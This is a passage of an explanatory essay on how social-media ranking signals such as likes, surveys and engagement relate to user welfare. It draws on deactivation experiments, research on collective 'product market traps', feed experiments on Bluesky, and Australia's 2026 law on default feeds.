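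The closeness estimates Meta developed for friend bubbles are a suitable input. Meta found that Reels had ranked some videos too low even though friends had interacted with them, because without information about closeness the ranking model couldn't learn why people valued them. Closeness will mostly raise the scores of such videos if the model predicts likes, but a model that predicts survey answers can also use it to learn when a like means less than usual and lower the score.

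Closeness would still not distinguish a sister whose videos someone loves from one whose videos they only put up with. Suppose a viewer likes 90% of the videos by each of two equally close friends, but watches 80% of one friend's videos to the end and only 10% of the other's. A model given the viewer's like and completion rates for each friend could discount likes on the second friend's videos much more. It might also use whether the viewer pressed like within a second or two, and whether the friend had just liked one of the viewer's own videos. For videos by strangers, useful inputs would include whether the creator had asked for support and how small their audience was.

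The model would also need enough survey answers about friends' videos. If Meta received 5,000 answers a day and 2% concerned friends' videos that the viewer had liked (both figures are invented), it would have 700 relevant answers after a week. Those would be enough to estimate an average discount to within about three percentage points, but far too few to learn a separate discount for each pair of friends. The model would therefore have to generalise from pairs who behave alike.

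### What each question rewards

Meta's interest question could help to identify likes given out of kindness. Someone who taps "like" on a friend's dull running videos to be supportive can truthfully say that the videos don't match her interests. The return question may not identify these likes, because she might well come back to support the friend's next video.

| Viewer | Matches your interests? | Likely to return for more? | Wants more for their own sake? |
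|---|---|---|---|
| Supports a friend's dull videos | No | Probably | No |
| Loves seeing a nephew grow up, but has no interest in babies | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Watches celebrity gossip and regrets it | Yes | Probably | No |
| Fixes a leaking tap with a repair video | Perhaps not | Probably not | Not until the next leak |

The second row shows that the interest question can overcorrect. If only 4 of the 40 people who liked the friend's post said it matched their interests, the model would give it a score of 0.04, even though 10 of them wanted more. People often value a post because of who is in it, and it isn't clear that a question about interests covers that.

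The repair video helped its viewer a great deal, but it would do badly on the return question because it solved the problem. This is a drawback of choosing a question by how well it predicts return. A company could test twenty questions and find that "Do you find it hard to stop watching?" was the best predictor, yet nobody would take a "yes" as a sign of welfare. Bakhshi and colleagues' question is much more reasonable, but they too judged it mainly by how well it predicted return. Even the interest survey was meant to keep people coming back. According to its abstract, making people feel "this app knows me!" should lead to long-term retention.

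A company's interests often coincide with its users', and the fall in reported content suggests that they did here. But if a better feed would let people get what they want in ten minutes and leave, a survey question chosen to predict whether users come back is unlikely to reveal that.

Neither question is about regret. YouTube users told Mozilla Foundation researchers that they watched "guilty pleasures" they did not want recommended again. A guilty pleasure may match someone's interests very well, so that person could rate it highly and be shown more of it.

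These survey answers also leave out effects on other people. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but says it doesn't want to recommend them and relies on human evaluators to identify them. Facebook has asked users directly whether a post is "good for the world", but Cunningham and colleagues cite a claim by former employees that the company chose this question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. They also note that a company can use an innocuous question to justify a controversial decision to demote certain posts. This is a reason for companies to publish how they chose their questions, though it doesn't make the answers false.

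Well-being is harder to measure because a change in ranking usually has little effect on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that such changes typically move broad measures of well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A conventional test needs about 6,300 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. If Meta divided 10 million users into two equal groups and 2% answered, it could collect 100,000 answers per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations.

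Even a large survey may not detect an effect on well-being. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the change to meaningful social interactions and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the new ranking and people who had gone six months without it. Staff at the 2024 workshop had more success with narrow questions, such as whether teenagers had received unwanted messages from strangers. Some platforms also ask people about their last session when they next open the app. Meta could ask then whether they were glad they had spent the time, since someone who watched gossip until 2 a.m. would have had time to think about it.

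## Experiments that take away the platform or its ranking

A survey about a video can show whether someone wanted to see it, but not whether they would be better off without the feed or the whole app. Economists have studied this by paying people to deactivate their accounts and comparing them with people who kept theirs. The results don't depend on interpreting likes, watch time or return visits.

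### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socialising with family and friends. They knew less about the news, had less polarised political views and reported higher well-being. After the experiment ended, they still used Facebook much less than before.

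The experiment also measured how much money people would demand to give up Facebook. The median was $100, according to *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023). Someone who demands payment presumably expects to be worse off without Facebook, yet people who gave it up said they felt better. They also valued it less afterwards. Allcott and colleagues therefore suggest that the usual economic measure, which adds up such valuations, may overstate how much people benefit.

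The two measures don't have to agree. People may want to follow the news or keep up with relatives even if this doesn't make them happier. The valuation can also include concern for others, just as a like can. If a woman uses Facebook mainly to encourage her brother, who posts his paintings there, she will demand more money to leave. If her motive is commitment in Sen's sense, leaving may not lower her own welfare, so the amount she demands would overstate Facebook's benefit to her.

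Two much larger experiments took place before the 2020 presidential election. In *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, Kim, Lazer and colleagues (2024) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, a random subset of whom deactivated their accounts for six weeks. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) compared the emotional state of this subset with that of people who deactivated for only the first week. Compared with the one-week group, the six-week group improved on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

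These effects are small. An improvement of 0.060 would move someone from the middle of a normal distribution to about the 52nd percentile. If the comparison group still felt some benefit from their own week away, the true effects are somewhat larger. But participants knew whether they had left, and those who believe a break from social media is healthy may have reported feeling better because of that belief. An exploratory analysis suggests the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

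If giving less weight to supportive likes improved people's emotional state a tenth as much as leaving Facebook did, a conventional test would need about 440,000 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

In these experiments, most participants' friends stayed on the platform. Someone who leaves Instagram alone may miss invitations and jokes that everyone else has seen, which wouldn't happen if all their friends left too. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in the published version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They surveyed more than 1,000 US college students in the summer of 2023, some about TikTok and others about Instagram or map apps.

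The students who used an app first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate it for four weeks while everyone else kept it. The researchers used a method that rewards honest answers, in which a computer picks an amount. If that amount is more than a student's stated minimum, the student may be selected to deactivate and receive it. If it is less, the student keeps the account and gets nothing. Stating a higher minimum therefore never raises the amount paid. Suppose a student's true minimum is $50. If she says $80 and the computer picks $60, she misses the chance of a payment she would have been glad to take. If she says $30 and the computer picks $40, she may have to deactivate for less than the app is worth to her.

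Students made a series of choices between keeping the account and deactivating it for a given sum. The next offer was lower if they accepted and higher if they refused. A student who refused $40 but accepted $60 was recorded as requiring $50. According to the 2023 version of the paper, 88% of students passed a check of whether they understood how asking for more would affect their chance of being paid.

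The researchers then described a large-scale study they would run if they could recruit more than two-thirds of the students at a university. Each student stated how much they would need to be paid to leave the platform if all other participants had also been asked to leave for money.

Finally, students imagined that the researchers had picked them to decide whether all participating students, including themselves, would deactivate or stay. The researchers would pay the other students whatever they required. A student who chose to have everyone leave then saw offers of money to let everyone stay, and the amount she turned down showed how much she would give up to have everyone leave. A student who chose to have everyone stay saw offers of money to change that decision.

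Bursztyn and colleagues report these averages for people who used the apps.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | must be paid $55 | must be paid $47 |
| Leaving when other students have also been asked to | must be paid $39 | must be paid $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

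Most TikTok users in a study by Bursztyn and colleagues wanted to be paid to leave the platform if others stayed, but would have paid for everyone to leave. The researchers call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

### Why both use and valuation overstate welfare

Let U(use, N) be a student's welfare from using the app when a share N of other students use it, and let U(leave, N) be their welfare without it. Set U(leave, 0), a campus where nobody uses the app, to zero. The payment for leaving alone measures

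U(use, N) − U(leave, N)

while the value of the app's existence is just U(use, N). The two are equal only if U(leave, N) is zero, which means that people without the app don't mind others having it. For TikTok, the first quantity is $55 and the second is −$24, so U(leave, N) is −24 − 55 = −$79. For Instagram, it is −6 − 47 = −$53.

If we treat two students as average TikTok users and the second row of the table as a campus where nobody else uses the app, each student's welfare in dollars is as follows.

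| | Other student uses TikTok | Other student leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses TikTok | −24 | 39 |
| Student leaves | −79 | 0 |

Each student is better off using TikTok whatever the other does, by $55 in one case and $39 in the other. So both use it and end up at −$24, although they would have been at $0 if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to leave wouldn't be enough, because each would then gain by going back.

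A record of use shows only that −24 is better than −79. The $55 payment measures the difference between those two numbers but doesn't reveal that both are below zero. Return visits have the same limitation. Suppose TikTok starts telling people who haven't opened the app which of their classmates' jokes they have missed, and this lowers the welfare of someone who leaves alone from −79 to −99. The payment for leaving alone rises from $55 to $75, and users probably return more reliably, but the people who use the app are no better off. As Bursztyn and colleagues point out, companies have an incentive to make life without their products worse.

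This can happen to people with perfect self-control, so it is a different problem from temptation, though both may be present. In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), 76% of the Instagram users who wished the app were gone gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying, compared with 40% of the TikTok users who wished the same of TikTok. Other reasons included entertainment, information and addiction.

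In the earlier experiments, people who quit Facebook or Instagram on their own felt slightly better, which is harder to explain. If being off the app while others stay is as bad as −$79 suggests, they should have felt worse. One possible reason is that the studies covered different people and one of the apps was different. Students may also overestimate how bad leaving would be, since they stated their prices before trying it. Bursztyn and colleagues accept that the exclusion people fear could be real or a misperception. If it is partly a misperception, some students could benefit from leaving without waiting for everyone else.

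### How far the students' answers can be trusted

Students could offer up to $200 for everyone to leave, but those who required no payment to leave alone could not offer to pay to do so. This difference could inflate the average payment required to leave alone. But only 8% of TikTok users and 14% of Instagram users required no payment, and the 2023 version of the paper recorded each of them at −$10. Even if they were all recorded at −$210, the average for leaving alone would be about $39 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, still well above the averages for leaving together.

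A more serious limitation is that only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who began the surveys agreed to join the deactivation study. According to the 2023 version, 42% of the Instagram users who refused said they didn't want to be without their account while friends were still on it. The averages therefore leave out many people who would find it especially hard to leave on their own. Some of them might also want everyone to leave, since 39% of those who refused preferred a world without Instagram.

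Students also answered differently when the researchers asked about a world without the app. Only 33% of TikTok users preferred such a world, although 60% would have paid for everyone on campus to leave for four weeks. A month's break may appeal to someone who wouldn't want TikTok to disappear for good. Among Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without the app, more than the 46% who would have paid for the break. The amounts students would pay are better evidence about a temporary break on campus than about whether the apps should exist.

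Bursztyn and colleagues argue that their figures understate how much people would pay for everyone to leave, because friends elsewhere would keep their accounts and some students on campus would not comply. Students who thought the large-scale study was more likely to happen were also willing to pay more. Their argument seems reasonable for Instagram, where missing out was the main reason people gave for staying. It is less certain for TikTok, where permanently losing strangers' videos might matter more than what classmates are doing.

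### Would students pay for their classmates' sake?

A student choosing for the whole campus might be thinking of other people. She might give up $10 because she believes her roommate would sleep better without TikTok, even if she expects no benefit herself. She might also hesitate to take away something her friends enjoy. The promise to pay those friends the amount they required should remove much of that worry, and may even have made "everyone leaves" look like a way to get them some money.

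Non-users may be especially likely to answer this way. Among them, 83% would have paid for others to leave TikTok, and 56% for others to leave Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues take these answers as direct evidence that users impose costs on non-users. That is plausible, but some non-users may just think TikTok is bad for their classmates. The Instagram figure is very imprecise, since the 2023 version of the paper lists only 25 non-users.

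The researchers ran the same study with map apps to test whether students wanted everyone to leave TikTok because they disliked technology companies or seeing people on their phones. If so, the students should have felt similarly about maps. But they would have needed a substantial payment for everyone to give up maps, and only 5% preferred a world without them. This makes a general dislike of apps an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out concern for classmates, because few people think map apps harm their users by, for example, keeping them awake.

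Such concern would matter most when researchers add up the answers. If the roommate would pay $30 for her own sake and the student would pay $10 for the roommate's sake, the $40 total counts the roommate's benefit twice. A ranking that includes both an author's gain and a friend's sympathy double-counts in a similar way. Researchers could estimate this part of the payment by asking students to choose for a distant university where they know nobody. A student who would pay for strangers there to leave TikTok has no fear of missing out on what they are doing, so the payment would reflect concern or disapproval.

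### Hiding toxic posts

Deactivation removes the good posts along with the bad, so it can't show what a better feed would do. In a ProMarket article, a researcher describes an experiment that removed only toxic content. In summer 2022, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension for six weeks. For a random group, the extension hid any post or comment that an algorithm predicted at least two people in ten would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

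People whose feeds had less toxic content spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked fewer advertisements there. An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They moved some of their time to other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts were also less toxic. The platforms' algorithms kept selecting as much toxic content for them as before.

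A company that ranked by engagement would have reason to reject this change, but the time people spent can't show whether they were worse off. The researchers therefore ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which they varied how toxic the posts were. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click to see the comments. To measure welfare, they asked people how much money they would want to do a future task that involved reading similar posts. Someone who finds the posts unpleasant should ask for more.

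The welfare results were mixed. Some toxic posts made people worse off, but the article doesn't report an overall loss. The experiment therefore shows that people's curiosity about a post is poor evidence that seeing it benefits them, but it doesn't show that all users would be better off if platforms hid everything above the same threshold. The two measures also came from different groups in different settings, so the experiment can't show which Facebook users gained from spending less time on the site.

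Asking people how much they would have to be paid to read posts has an advantage over asking whether they want to see them, because accepting less money in a researcher's task doesn't help the posts' author. The author's benefit b in the earlier rule for liking is therefore close to zero. Researchers could use the same method to study altruistic likes by asking people their price for reading another twenty posts by each of several friends. Someone who likes everything a cousin writes but would want $15 to read more of it is probably liking those posts for the cousin's sake. The researchers would have to keep the price secret from the cousin so that politeness didn't affect the answers.

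### Three feeds on Bluesky

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a study in *Nature*, led by William Brady, that changed the ranking. The researchers recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who actively used Bluesky and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement. Another showed the newest posts first, the same kind of baseline as in the Twitter audit. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly, and more to constructive discussion.

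The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used it came to see their network as more hostile to political opponents. They also underestimated how inappropriate others considered toxic posts, which may make such posts seem more acceptable than they are.

After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. Although the feeds showed users different material, the engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared compared with the other two. A company that looked only at those actions would have had little reason to prefer one feed to another.

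Enjoyment is a narrower measure of welfare than the mood index in the deactivation experiments, but a change in ranking is much more likely to affect enjoyment. The result may not apply to calmer times or other platforms. Bluesky's users lean left, and many of them may have wanted angry political posts even less than usual after their candidate lost. The diversified feed also changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show whether people enjoyed it because it had fewer toxic posts, fewer posts by the same few accounts or better discussions.

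### Australia's law on the default feed

In September 2026, the Australian government proposed letting users turn off recommendations. *My Feed, My Way* (2026), a release from the Prime Minister of Australia, said that platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed with or without personalised recommendations. The plan was part of a wider online safety bill, the Digital Duty of Care, which the government introduced in October, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia introduces digital safety bill* (2026).

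ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill on 25 November, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House. The opposition leader has promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election, and the US ambassador objected that it would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Users don't have the new choice yet. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that the government is still consulting on the detailed rules, which the law empowers the minister to set, and that the wider law has a 12-month transition.

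GeekRadar notes that the plan concerns which accounts appear and leaves the order of their posts open, although news reports often describe the alternative as a chronological feed. If Instagram removed strangers' posts and ranked the rest by predicted likes, friends' posts would compete mainly with each other, and those that people like for altruistic reasons could still come first.

Adam Mosseri, who announced Facebook's 2018 ranking change and now runs Instagram, criticised the plan two days after the government released it. *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claims that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. He said such feeds fill with posts from companies, brands and publishers.

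The fall in engagement is weak evidence that users are worse off, since they may have left sooner because they were satisfied or because they couldn't find anything worth seeing. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reports that platforms have repeatedly said engagement declines without an algorithm, but suggests that less scrolling might be good for society even if it costs the companies money.

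Constantin argues that Mosseri's warning is only about engagement and time, not harm to users. But Mosseri also mentioned satisfaction, which is closer to a measure of welfare and could be a good reason to keep ranking. The report of his remarks, however, gives no satisfaction figures or details of what Instagram asked, whom it asked or how long they had used the unranked feed.

The length of time matters because people chose whom to follow while an algorithm was hiding the posts that didn't interest them. Without the ranking, all of those posts appear at once, and people may need weeks to unfollow the accounts they don't want. Constantin adds that brands learned to post so often because Instagram's ranking rewarded it, and that brands might also change their behaviour if enough users switched.

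By contrast, in a 2026 YouGov poll reported in *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

These are stated preferences about types of feed, and many respondents may never have used both for long. Someone can dislike the word "algorithm" and still be disappointed by a feed without one. The heaviest users' answers deserve weight because they have the most experience of ranked feeds, but their preference has several possible explanations. They may use social media more because the algorithm suits them well, or because it exploits their impulses. They may also follow so many accounts that a chronological feed is unmanageable.

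Engagement data gives heavy users more influence than a poll does, because it counts hours or clicks instead of people. Suppose heavy users are 20% of respondents and account for 60% of the time spent. The poll's figures would then imply that the remaining 80% favour chronological feeds by 48% to 21.5%. Weighting people by time spent would shrink the overall lead for chronological feeds from 20 percentage points to 7. The lead would disappear if heavy users accounted for more than about 82% of the time.

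Letting each person choose respects these differences, but the default will probably matter more than the choice, since few people change their settings. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill*, reports that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless users asked for them. Individual choice also does little about a collective trap. A student who turns off recommendations while all her friends keep them may miss the videos they talk about at lunch, and turn recommendations back on even if she would prefer that nobody had them.

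The transition period would be a good time to test this. Regulators could have platforms turn recommendations off by default for everyone at some randomly chosen universities, for only some students at others, and for nobody at the rest. After three months, students could report how satisfied they were and how much they would need to be paid to keep or change their feed. If students were more satisfied when everyone around them had switched than when they had switched alone, Instagram's figures for individual users would understate what a common default could do.
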